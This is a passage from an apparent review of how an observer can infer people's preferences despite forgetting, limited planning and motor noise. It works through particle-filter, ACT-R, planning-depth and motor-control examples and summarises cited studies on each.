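P(h̃, θ | data) ∝ P(action | h̃, θ) × Σ P(h̃ | h̃′, θ) × P(h̃′, θ | earlier data)

The sum is over every memory h̃′ the person might have had one step earlier. The number of possible memory sequences soon becomes too large for an exact calculation, so Zhu and colleagues use an approximation called nested particle filtering. A particle is a weighted guess. The outer particles are guesses about the forgetting rate, and each has its own inner particles, which are guesses about what someone with that forgetting rate now remembers.

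Suppose, for example, that an observer has two outer guesses at the decay rate, 0.1 and 0.7, which start with equal weight. Each has ten inner guesses at what the person remembers. The person has just seen the ball and stepped back into the hallway, and the observer simulates one round of decay in all twenty inner guesses. At a rate of 0.1, about nine of the ten still contain the ball, and at a rate of 0.7, about three do.

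The person now turns round and walks back to the room. We assume that someone who remembers the ball does this 2% of the time, and someone who has forgotten it does so 80% of the time.

| Guess for θ | Memories that still contain the ball | Probability of walking back | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.566 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

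The inner weights change too. Under the guess of 0.1, the weight of the one memory without the ball rises from 10% to 82%. Averaged over both guesses, the probability that the person has forgotten the ball rises from 40% to 96%. The observer has therefore learned something from a single action about both the person's general forgetfulness and what they remember now. The observer keeps the new weights and repeats the procedure after the next action.

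The example uses the same 2% and 80% for both forgetting rates to keep the arithmetic short. The actual method looks up the policy for each rate, because a person who forgets everything immediately would not bother to walk back.

### Results in the maze

Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on 100 steps of behaviour, spread over several trips through the maze, for simulated people with each of the eleven forgetting rates. The observer began by giving all eleven rates equal weight. By the end, the posterior mean was within 0.0087 of the true rate (standard error 0.0035). The error had fallen by 90% at step 45 and by 95% at step 78, and most of the improvement came in the first two or three trips.

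In a run where the true rate was 0.4, the filter could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because people with either rate often take the same actions. After more observations, it eventually rated 0.4 as more likely.

These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The true rates came from the same list of eleven values that the observer considered, so the filter could find the exact rate. A real person's rate might not be on the list (0.43, for example), or might change when they are tired. The observer also knew how the maze worked and the rule by which memories decayed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is probably too simple for real people. It is also unclear how error-prone the simulated people were, because the main text and the appendix define the noise setting in opposite ways.

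### When to remind and when to advise

Knowing how forgetful someone is can help an assistant choose how to support them. Zhu and colleagues added a simulated assistant that watches the person in the maze and knows where the goal is. At each step it can do nothing, remind the person of something they saw earlier, which carries a small penalty, or tell them which way to go, which carries a larger one. The assistant's reward is the person's reward minus these penalties. It uses the particle filter to track what the person remembers.

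The assistant learned to leave people alone when their forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. For people with rates between 0.4 and 0.8, it intervened much more often, with both reminders and directions. It usually gave the reminders just before the turn. At rates of 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, since these people would probably forget a reminder immediately.

This result depends partly on how the simulated people respond to help. They always trust a reminder, which fully restores the forgotten sighting, and they follow directions only when they are unsure what to do. Real people may doubt a correct reminder or follow bad directions too readily, and either could change which kind of help is best.

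The assistant has to know what the person wants before it can give directions. A reminder leaves the choice to the person, so it is safer when the assistant is unsure of their preferences. The assistant still needs some idea of which facts are worth mentioning, which in the simulation came from a rule based on prior knowledge of the task.

### What inferring the goal as well would take

Zhu and colleagues infer how much a person forgets, but they assume the observer already knows that everyone is trying to reach the matching arm. An observer who didn't know this would need the posterior P(R, θ, h̃ | data), which adds the reward function R to the unknowns. The particle filter could in principle handle this by using pairs of R and θ as its outer guesses. But each pair needs its own policy, and each policy takes a lot of computation. With twenty candidate reward functions, the observer would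 need 220 policies instead of eleven.

Some difficulties would remain even with more computing power. For example, one person might have θ = 1 and want to reach the matching arm, while another has perfect memory but would be equally happy in either arm. Neither gains anything by visiting the room, and both lose reward by taking longer, so both walk to the junction and turn at random. The observer could not tell which person is forgetful and which is indifferent, however many trips they made through this maze.

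A maze in which the object is visible from the junction would distinguish the forgetful person from the indifferent one. The forgetful person would go to the matching arm, while the indifferent person would keep turning at random. A well-timed reminder could also distinguish them, if the person can remember it for a step or two. Someone who changes direction after hearing it cares about the object.

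Less extreme forgetting is easier to separate from indifference. If someone goes back to the room, this suggests that they have forgotten the object and care which one it was, unless they just like being in the room. Inferring forgetting and preferences together is therefore most promising when people do something about their forgetting, such as checking again or writing a note, and least promising when they give up and guess.

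### How people's memories fade

Psychologists have tested more detailed rules of forgetting on people. One of the best known belongs to ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that researchers have developed over four decades. As Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, ACT-R assumes that every encounter with a piece of information leaves a trace, and that each trace weakens with age. The activation of a memory m at time t measures how easily it comes to mind:

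B(m, t) = ln Σ (t − tᵢ)^(−d)

The sum runs over the traces, tᵢ is the time of the i-th encounter, and d is the decay rate. Activation is the logarithm of the odds of recalling the memory, so an activation of zero means a 50% chance.

Suppose a diner last ate at restaurant A 4 and 100 days ago, and at restaurant B 1, 4 and 25 days ago. With d = 0.5 and time in days, the traces of A add up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Its activation is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51, and the diner recalls it with probability 0.6/1.6, or about 38%. The traces of B add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, which gives an activation of 0.53 and a recall probability of 63%. For a diner with d = 1, the probabilities are 21% for A and 56% for B. Faster forgetting thus lowers recall more for the restaurant that the diner visits less.

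In this formula, forgetting depends on past choices. Each lunch at B adds a trace and makes B easier to recall, while the memory of A fades. The diner's visits can therefore drift towards B even if their taste never changes, and an observer who assumes a constant forgetting rate may mistake the drift for a growing liking for B. The example of the ten lunches left out this effect because it fixed the forgetting rate at 80%.

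Memory may work this way because it keeps information available in proportion to how likely the person is to need it. Stocco and colleagues describe research which found that the chance of seeing a word again in newspaper titles, or of getting another email from the same sender, falls along a similar curve as time passes.

In ACT-R, forgetting slows over time, whereas the rule in the maze assumes the same chance of forgetting at every step. If someone sees an object once and forgets it according to the ACT-R formula with d = 0.5, they recall it with probability 50% after one step and 20% after sixteen. An observer who assumes the maze rule would infer θ = 0.5 from the first figure and about 0.1 from the second. If this observer estimated θ over one step and applied it to sixteen, they would expect the person to remember the object about once in 65,000 tries instead of once in five. They would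 then wrongly attribute many choices to forgetting when those choices reflect what the person wants.

The basic formula also needs a correction. It implies that two encounters close together help later recall more than two that are further apart, because the earlier trace has had less time to fade. Experiments consistently find the opposite, which psychologists call the spacing effect. A later version of ACT-R therefore gives each trace its own decay rate:

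dᵢ = c × exp(B(m, tᵢ)) + α

A trace decays faster if the memory was already highly active when the trace formed, so cramming produces traces that don't last. α is specific to each person, and Stocco and colleagues cite evidence that it is stable across sessions and materials.

*Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* (Hake, van der Velde and colleagues, 2026) estimated this kind of personal forgetting rate in 51 people aged 55 to 85, 24 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. They took eight-minute online quizzes every week for up to a year. Their memory scores correlated at 0.70 on average between assessments. The model's predictions of each person's average accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.72 in the impaired group and 0.56 in the other, though the researchers had fitted some of the model's settings to the same quizzes.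 As in the maze, the goal was known, because everyone was trying to give the right answer.

A forgetting rate from one task may still not apply to another. *Adaptive forgetting speed in working memory* reports experiments in which people came to forget faster or slower depending on the pattern of the task. In one experiment the difference was clear by the third block of trials, but in a second it was not statistically clear by the fourth. These experiments tested working memory, which holds information for a short time, while the quizzes tested facts that people were trying to learn. The maze is a working-memory task, so its assumption of a fixed θ is more doubtful than the quiz results might suggest.

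### Choosing between things half remembered

People may know that an option exists without recalling what it is like. In the maze, a person who forgets the sighting goes back to even odds. *Effective Connectivity between Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Controls Preferential Choices* (Gluth, Sommer and colleagues, 2015) found that real people instead favour an option they remember over one whose details they have forgotten, and reject the remembered option only if it is very unattractive.

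Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth (2018) replicated the effect in *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*. Their 90 participants arrived hungry and rated 48 snacks. In each of 24 rounds, they saw six snacks, each in its own square on a screen, and then did a distracting task with numbers. Next, they chose between pairs of squares without seeing what was in them. At the end of the round, they tried to name the snack in each square, which showed what they had remembered.

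When participants remembered only one snack of a pair, they often took it even if they had rated it below average. The sensible rule would be to take it only if it was better than the average snack. The effect was fairly large, at 0.78 standard deviations, among the 64 people who met the study's criteria.

Kraemer, Fontanesi and colleagues (2020), in *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions*, used the same data to estimate the value that people assign to a snack they have forgotten. Their model implies a choice rule of this form:

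P(choose the remembered snack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(V − γ)))

V is the value of the remembered snack, measured in standard deviations from the average, and k sets how strongly value affects choice. The cognitive parameter γ replaces the value of the forgotten snack. It would be zero for an unbiased person, but the estimate was −0.54, so people treated a forgotten snack as if it were about half a standard deviation worse than average.

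Ignoring this bias distorts the inferred preference and can reverse its sign. With k = 1, a person whose remembered snack has a value of −0.3 chooses it 56% of the time. An observer who knows that the other snack was forgotten, but sets γ to zero, infers a value of +0.24 and wrongly concludes that the person likes the snack more than average. The error arises because the observer's model includes forgetting but not how people respond to it.

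Some of the bias makes sense, because a forgotten snack was probably a little worse than average. Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth found that participants were more likely to remember snacks they liked. But the forgotten snacks were only 0.11 standard deviations below average, and correcting for this reduced the bias by about 7%. People who thought their memory favoured good snacks also tended to show a stronger bias, as if they reasoned that anything they had forgotten couldn't have been very good.

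The link between liking and remembering shows that preferences and memory are not always independent. The researchers designed the task to keep this link small, so it may be stronger in everyday life. The link is also nonlinear, since participants remembered the snacks they liked least better than those they liked slightly less than average. Participants judged fairly accurately how often they had remembered each snack, which gives some support to the assumption in the maze that people know how forgetful they are. However, they overestimated how much liking a snack helped them remember it.

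The bias also depends on whether the options are pleasant. Weilbächer, Kraemer and Gluth (2020) repeated the task with appealing and unpleasant pictures, and with gains and losses of money, testing 36 people in each experiment. The bias towards remembered options was stronger for gains than for losses. With losses, participants leaned slightly towards the forgotten option, perhaps hoping it would be less bad, but this reversal was too small to distinguish from no bias. A bias measured with snacks may therefore not apply when someone is choosing between two unpleasant chores.

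Kraemer and colleagues show that two explanations of the bias can predict almost the same choices. In the first, people always compare the remembered snack with a pessimistic guess about the other one. In the second, they sometimes just take the snack they remember, and otherwise compare the two without bias. The difference affects what an observer can learn, because a choice made by just taking the remembered snack contains no information about how much the person likes it. Response times favoured the first explanation. People were slowest when the remembered snack was somewhat below average, and so hardest to compare with a pessimistic guess, whereas the second explanation predicts the slowest decisions when it is exactly average.

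Forgetting also makes choices less consistent. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, a review by Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues (2022), reports that people's choices matched their own ratings less closely when they had to recall the options than when they could see them. A single level of Boltzmann noise therefore won't fit both situations. In an eye-tracking version of the task, participants looked at remembered and forgotten options for about the same time, so tracking their gaze does not reveal which options they have forgotten.

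These experiments suggest that the content of a reminder matters. The simulated assistant restored the lost memory completely, but a message that only names a restaurant may leave a person knowing that it exists but not what they thought of it, much like a participant looking at a square whose snack they have forgotten. If they still don't go, the assistant shouldn't conclude that they dislike the restaurant. Their choice would be more informative if the reminder included what they ordered last time and whether they enjoyed it.

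Gluth and colleagues also inferred memory from behaviour, as Zhu and colleagues later did. They used people's choices to calculate the probability that each person had remembered each snack. These probabilities correlated with activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, when the person first saw where the snack was. This correlation is independent evidence that real people's choices can reveal what they have forgotten. But the researchers already had the participants' ratings of the snacks, so the study, like the maze experiments, inferred memory when preferences were known.

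Using ratings in this way assumes that preferences stay fixed while memory varies. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* describes an experiment in which 235 people chose between paintings and their preferences changed. The value they placed on a rejected painting moved in the opposite direction to the value of the chosen one, so a disappointing choice made the rejected painting more attractive. The effect was stronger in people who better remembered which paintings had appeared together. For these people, a change in memory would also have changed their preferences, and an observer who modelled the two separately would have to decide which to hold fixed.

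## What can be inferred when people plan only a few steps ahead?

A person may notice every option and remember every fact but not work out where each option leads. A chess player can see the whole board and miss that a tempting capture loses the queen three moves later. An observer who assumes that the player foresaw the loss would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose the queen.

### One fork, opposite preferences

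A walker comes to a fork between two trails. Each trail has three stretches, and neither has an exit before the end.

| Trail | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Lake | Forest | Forest |
| Right | Forest | Lake | Lake |

Suppose a walker chooses a trail that passes a lake and then two forests over one that passes a forest and then two lakes. If they considered only the first stretch of each trail, they prefer lakes. If they considered all three stretches, they prefer forests. If they considered the first two, both trails offered one lake and one forest, so an observer can't infer a preference from the choice.

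Let each stretch of the walker's preferred scenery be worth 2 and each stretch of the other be worth 1. If the walker follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they go left with these probabilities:

| | Looks one stretch ahead | Looks two ahead | Looks three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers lakes | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Prefers forests | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A lake-lover who looks one stretch ahead and a forest-lover who looks three ahead go left equally often at this fork, so watching them there for longer wouldn't help an observer tell them apart. The observer could instead learn each walker's taste by offering two shorter trails, one with a single stretch of lake and the other with a single stretch of forest, because looking further ahead makes no difference there. Their choices at the original fork would then show how far ahead they look.

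### Ways to write the limit down

The walker in the table has a fixed horizon, counting everything up to h stretches ahead and nothing beyond. A researcher could instead use a discount factor γ, so that distant stretches count for less. A lake-lover then favours the left trail when γ + γ² is less than 1, or γ is below about 0.62. With hyperbolic discounting, they favour it when the discount rate k is above about 0.71.

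The planning limit can also be modelled as a chance of stopping early. If the walker always considers the first stretch and continues to each further one with probability c, a lake-lover goes left more often than right when c is below 0.62. These rules agree at the fork but can differ elsewhere, such as when a waterfall worth 100 is added at the end of the right-hand trail. A walker with a horizon of two stretches still ignores the waterfall, a walker with γ = 0.5 almost always heads for it, and a walker who sometimes stops early heads for it only when they think that far ahead.

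A search budget limits how many positions a person examines, not how many steps ahead they look. If each position leads to two others, looking three steps ahead along every route means examining 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions. With the same budget, a person could instead look 14 steps ahead along a single promising route.

The choice of rule matters because researchers often treat discounting as a taste and a short horizon as a limit. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that the two can look alike. The people in their model are perfectly patient but foresee the future through noisy mental simulations. They sensibly give a blurred estimate less weight and fall back on what is typical. If a typical reward is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, their average estimate of a reward u is

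u / (1 + αt)

Here α is the noise variance added per step, divided by the variance of rewards in general. The formula is the same as for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. Someone with α = 1 treats a reward of 10 three steps away as if it were worth 2.5, just as an impatient person with k = 1 does. But if an assistant showed both people clearly what lay ahead, only the first would choose differently.

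### Giving in and taking the long way round

Evans and colleagues add another question to the model of the diner and the donut shop, which is whether people foresee their own impatience. In their model, the expected utility of an action a that is d steps away is

EU(a, d) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(a′, d + 1)]

where a′ is the next action the person expects to take. A person whom Evans and colleagues call Naive imagines choosing a′ with today's distance still in mind. A Sophisticated person imagines choosing it on arrival, when the delay is zero. Only the Sophisticated person predicts their own behaviour correctly.

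Alice is Naive and Beth is Sophisticated. Both have the same tastes and impatience as the hyperbolic diner in the earlier example, with k = 1, a donut worth 6 and a café meal worth 10. The café is again 13 steps away, and the direct route passes a donut shop after 10. This time, another branch of the same chain is 9 steps away in a different direction. At the start, Alice values that branch at 6/10 = 0.60 and the café at 0.71, so she sets off for the café. Like the earlier diner, she gives in on the way and buys a donut at the shop she passes.

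Beth knows that she would do the same, so she expects the direct route to end at a donut worth 6/11 ≈ 0.55. She instead takes a detour to the café that avoids the shop, which is worth 10/16 ≈ 0.63 even with two extra steps. If the detour took three extra steps, its value would fall to 0.59, and she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

An observer can infer more from Beth's detour than from Alice's lapse. A patient person with poor foresight might also end up in the donut shop, but would have no reason to avoid walking past it.

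Several explanations usually fit a single walk. Alice may have given in to temptation, not known that the nearer branch was open, or preferred the further one. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been heading there thinking it was open. The unknowns depend on one another, since her liking for noodles affects how well the model explains the walk only if she thought she could get some.

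In a study by Evans and colleagues, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched the participants', and mistaken beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains a walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. In the example, Alice must value the donut at more than 2.5, which is what the café is worth to her from the shop door, or she would walk past it. But if she valued it at more than about 7.1, she would have gone to the nearer branch.

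Another 50 people saw the three episodes in which the diner chose donuts twice and the café once. 54% of them thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people do more than count visits, which would have favoured donuts by two to one.

### Plans that run out

Alice's short-sighted plan still gets her something to eat, but some such plans fail completely. An observer who assumes that people plan well will rule out a goal as soon as the person makes it unreachable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models people who plan for a while, act on whatever partial plan they have, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

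The amount of thinking is a random search budget. After examining each position, the person carries on with probability q, and they stop once they have felt like giving up r times. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values in the main tests, they examine 38 positions on average. They choose which position s to examine next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / τ)

where f(s) is the number of steps needed to reach s plus a rough guess at the number remaining. The parameter τ sets how haphazard the search is. At τ = 0.5, a position that looks one step better is 7.4 times as likely to come next.

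In one test, a player crosses a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block some of the gems, and each key works only once. The player's rough guess at the remaining distance ignores the doors, so they may use their only key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, then find another locked door behind it. An observer who allows for short planning takes this as evidence that the player wanted the blue gem, while one who assumes that the player planned the whole route takes it as evidence that they didn't, because the gem is now out of reach.

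The observer can make these inferences while the player is still moving. The observer uses a particle filter, as Zhu and colleagues did for forgetting, but each particle is a guess at the player's goal and current partial plan. The observer extends a guessed plan only when the player reaches the end of it, whereas a standard Bayesian IRL program has to calculate a full policy for every possible goal before the player moves.

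Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Bayesian IRL that assume Boltzmann rationality. One version received the players' routes in advance, an advantage no real observer has, and could concentrate its calculations on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three-quarters of the way through a route, and its average computing time per step.

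| Task | Limited planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, given the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The limited-planning method is much faster than the ordinary Boltzmann version in every task except the smallest. The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence about which model of people is right. The ordinary version failed mainly because it could not finish its calculations in the larger tasks, and the version with advance knowledge ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planning method in all four tasks. The test also favoured the limited-planning method, since the imperfect routes came from the same planning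 model that it assumed. The best evidence that it works on people is a small trial with routes from five human players, in which it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% of the time for the blocks.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of error. A person may briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when they mean "pear", and may carry out an action they did not intend, such as dropping a block. Most earlier models of how people understand each other's goals allowed only for noise in the choice of action. The few exceptions the paper lists include a 2015 workshop paper by Evans and Goodman on learning the preferences of bounded agents.

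They then asked people to guess a simulated player's goal at several points in each route. When the player wasted a key on the way to the red gem, participants correctly guessed red, even though they could see that the player would never reach it. The Boltzmann model shifted towards a yellow gem that needed no key. When the player spelled "paer", participants guessed "pear", while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away.

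Across all the routes, the full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 for the gems (18 people) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 people). These correlations measure agreement with human judges, who could share the model's errors. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the player could undo them in one or two moves. A brief lapse in planning looks much like a slip of the hand, so a separate model of planning is most useful when mistakes have lasting consequences.

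### How long did they think?

The planning limits in these studies describe people in general, but *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates a separate limit for each person or group. In a hypothetical example, someone goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, the person goes to the blue one. Boltzmann noise can't explain the change, because it depends only on the value of each option, not on how hard that option is to find.

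Write b for the amount of search a person does before acting, and η for the numbers that describe how b varies for that person. The observer averages over b:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | η) × P(a | s, R, b)

Computing the sum would be slow if every value of b needed its own search. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that can stop at any time and still return an action. A 20-step search also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so computing the whole sum takes about as long as computing its last term.

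Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated walkers in mazes with five exits. The walkers searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method had to infer both these depths and the value of each exit. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the inferred exit values. If so, the method recovered the cognitive limit much better than the preferences, even though the walkers followed exactly the rule it assumed.

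The chess study first used about 6 million human moves to train a program to judge positions and suggest likely moves. It then used 75,000 moves, with records of the players' ratings and time limits, to estimate how much the players searched. The estimates were higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect if they tracked real thinking. Inferring the amount of search instead of fixing it improved predictions only slightly, from 43.6% of moves to about 44.2%. The study also assumes that everyone wants to win, so it infers how far players' planning is limited, but not their preferences.

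### How far ahead do people look?

Chess is too complex for precise estimates of planning depth, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. In their model, a player scores positions by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising line of play first, drops lines that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The model predicted 41% of people's moves and also helped predict their response times and eye movements.

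Over five sessions, the estimated planning depth of 30 players rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 points they gained on the Elo scale of playing strength, and better attention accounted for 46. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. In another experiment, allowing 20 seconds per move instead of 5 increased depth by roughly 0.6 of a move, but the players did not win more because they also overlooked more patterns.

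The absolute depth of planning is much less certain than these changes. The model put most people at four to six moves, but its search stops at random, so it often continues after the choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping sooner, the estimates fell, and choices alone could not identify the right threshold for stopping. An observer can therefore be fairly confident that practice deepens planning without knowing whether a particular player looks three moves ahead or five. An error of that size can reverse the preference inferred at the fork in the trail.

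Beginners seem to look fewer steps ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. A model that looks only one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements of how fair a game would be. A model based on practised players, which looks about five steps ahead and scores positions with more expertise, explained 65%. The one-step model also broadly matched people's moves when they first played.

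People may also adjust their planning from one problem to the next. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave 65 people up to 90 puzzles in which they had to collect every gem on a grid without crossing their own path. Each puzzle required planning for between one and eight gems at a time. The planner that best matched people's first attempts was usually the one that planned only as far ahead as the puzzle required, and this adaptive planner matched them better than any planner with a fixed depth. When the researchers added random errors to the planners, however, they could no longer distinguish the adaptive one from one that always planned for eight gems, so someone who plans far ahead but carelessly can look like someone who plans only as far as necessary.

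Planning depth can vary even between branches of the same decision. Huys and colleagues reported in 2012 that people tend to stop exploring a branch once they meet a large loss, which is known as pruning. A walker who prunes may reject a trail that starts with a steep climb without considering the lakes beyond it, yet still look three stretches ahead on flat ground. An observer who assumed that the walker looked three stretches ahead on every trail would conclude that the walker didn't think the lakes were worth the climb.

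Pruning saves effort, and many researchers see it as part of a rational trade-off in which people keep thinking only while a better decision is worth the effort. Van Opheusden and colleagues cite evidence that people stop searching at close to the best moment. If this is right, planning depth depends partly on preferences. A walker who barely cares about scenery has little reason to look past the first stretch, so planning only a short way ahead is weak evidence that they don't mind which trail they take. An observer who assigns independent priors to preferences and planning depth ignores this evidence.

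### Inferring depth and reward from the same behaviour

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to infer a reward function while allowing planning depth to vary. The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward function and several policies, each based on the sum of rewards over a different number of steps. It then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The table shows the share of actions that different methods predicted correctly in episodes not used for training.

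| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with no planning limit | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth constant within an episode | 62% | 68% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying actions without inferring a reward | 69% | 79% |

Letting planning depth vary helped in both tasks. Near a vehicle, the method gave more weight to short planning for pedestrians and to longer planning for drivers, so a rule such as "danger makes people short-sighted" would have been wrong for the drivers. The drivers' result is less certain, because estimates of how much each person's depth changed varied considerably when the researchers retrained the model.

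Modelling depth clearly improved the predictions, but it changed the inferred reward functions, which matter more for preference inference, little more than retraining the standard method did. The new method's reward functions correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, while two runs of standard IRL correlated with each other at about 0.85 and 0.83. The new method also learns the reward function with every depth weighted equally, and only then estimates how depth varies, so information about a person's depth never affects the estimate of what they want. Each policy also includes a learned estimate of everything that comes after the steps it plans, so a depth of two steps is not a strict horizon.

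Planning depth appears to change with practice, time, the problem and sometimes the branch, which counts against assuming one fixed depth for everyone. But depth has to depend on something the observer can see or control. If it can vary without restriction, the observer can't infer anything from the choice at the fork, because some depth will reconcile either choice with either preference.

Time is one candidate. Suppose walkers at the fork have five seconds to decide on some days and several minutes on others, and they consider only the first stretch when rushed but all three when they have longer. With more time, a lake-lover will switch from left to right and a forest-lover from right to left. The observer doesn't need to measure either walker's planning depth exactly, as long as the extra time extends it from the first stretch to the whole trail. In the four-in-a-row experiment, 15 extra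 seconds added only about 0.6 of a move to planning depth, so the walkers might need much more time than that, or a map, to consider the whole trail.

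## What do movements and response times add?

A person can notice every option, remember what each one is like, plan correctly and still do something they didn't intend, because they also have to move. Suppose two keys on a touchscreen are centred at 0 and 6 mm, and someone taps at 4 mm. If taps scatter around the centre of the intended key in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the tap favours the second key by odds of

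exp(−(4 − 6)² / 2σ²) / exp(−(4 − 0)² / 2σ²) = exp(6 / σ²)

The parameter σ, here in millimetres, measures the person's motor noise. The odds favour the second key by about 400 to 1 when σ is 1, but only by about 1.5 to 1 when σ is 4. If the observer also knows that this person uses the first key three times as often as the second, the second key is still favoured by about 130 to 1 when σ is 1, but the first key is favoured by about 2 to 1 when σ is 4.

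People don't always aim at the centre of a key. Suppose the first key deletes a message and the second saves it. Someone who wants to save the message might aim at 8 mm to stay clear of the delete key. Someone who wants to delete it can aim at 0, since saving it by accident does no harm. A tap at 4 mm is equally far from both aims, so it is no evidence either way, however precise the person's movements are. The observer therefore needs to know both how noisy the person's movements are and how the person allows for that noise.

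### Do people allow for their own unsteadiness?

In an experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, people earned 100 points by quickly reaching out to touch a green circle on a screen. A red circle overlapped or touched the green one, and hitting the red circle lost them 100 or 500 points. As Zhang, Daw and Maloney explain in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (2013), participants shifted their aim as the conditions changed. They won 92% to 107% of the winnings expected from the best possible aim.

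This suggests that an observer who knows someone's motor noise can use how far they aim from a penalty area to infer how much they want to avoid the penalty. A person who aims 4 mm from the edge of a large penalty area lands in it about 2% of the time if their motor noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm, and 16% of the time if it is 4 mm. The same aim is therefore a sign of great caution in the first case and much less in the second.

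But winning nearly the maximum doesn't prove that people know how much their own movements vary. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who wrongly believes that their touches land evenly across a circle, and this person still earned 97% of the maximum. They then trained 18 people to hit targets on a touchscreen and asked them whether a circle or a rectangle would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. But eight people seemed to choose whichever shape was larger, and eight of the other ten chose as if their touches scattered equally in all directions.

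Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, changed people's motor noise during the experiment. They showed a moving pattern that triggers a reflex and pulls the hand sideways, in a direction the nine participants couldn't predict. The pattern made horizontal errors much more variable for eight of them and left vertical errors about the same. These eight then aimed further from the penalty circle, but they shifted their aim equally far whether the circle was beside the target or above it.

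An observer who assumed these people knew the shape of their own noise would expect them to leave more room at the sides. Since they didn't, the observer would conclude that they feared a penalty above the target more than one beside it, although the penalties were equal. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty* reports that people also plan the timing of their movements suboptimally when errors in one direction are penalized more heavily than errors in the other. It is therefore safer to treat a person's motor noise and their beliefs about it as separate parameters.

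### Noise that grows with force

Motor noise also depends on how hard someone moves. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, build on evidence that the variability of a movement grows in proportion to the strength of the motor command. In one dimension, a simple version of their model is

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + k u(t) ε

Here x is the position of the hand, u is the push it receives, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and k sets how quickly the noise grows with the size of the push. Suppose k is 0.1 and the hand has to travel 20 cm. A single push of 20 cm has an error of about 2 cm. Four pushes of 5 cm have errors of about 0.5 cm each, which partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 1 cm.

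A person may therefore move gently in order to be accurate. An observer who assumes constant noise misses this, and may conclude that the person dislikes effort. Sejnowski's *Making smooth moves* discusses a similar proposal by Harris and Wolpert, that people move smoothly as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Lower noise in gentle movements probably only partly explains why people slow down when a target is small. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* presents recordings from monkeys' brains which suggest that variability in planning a movement also matters.

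### Separating noise, effort and goals

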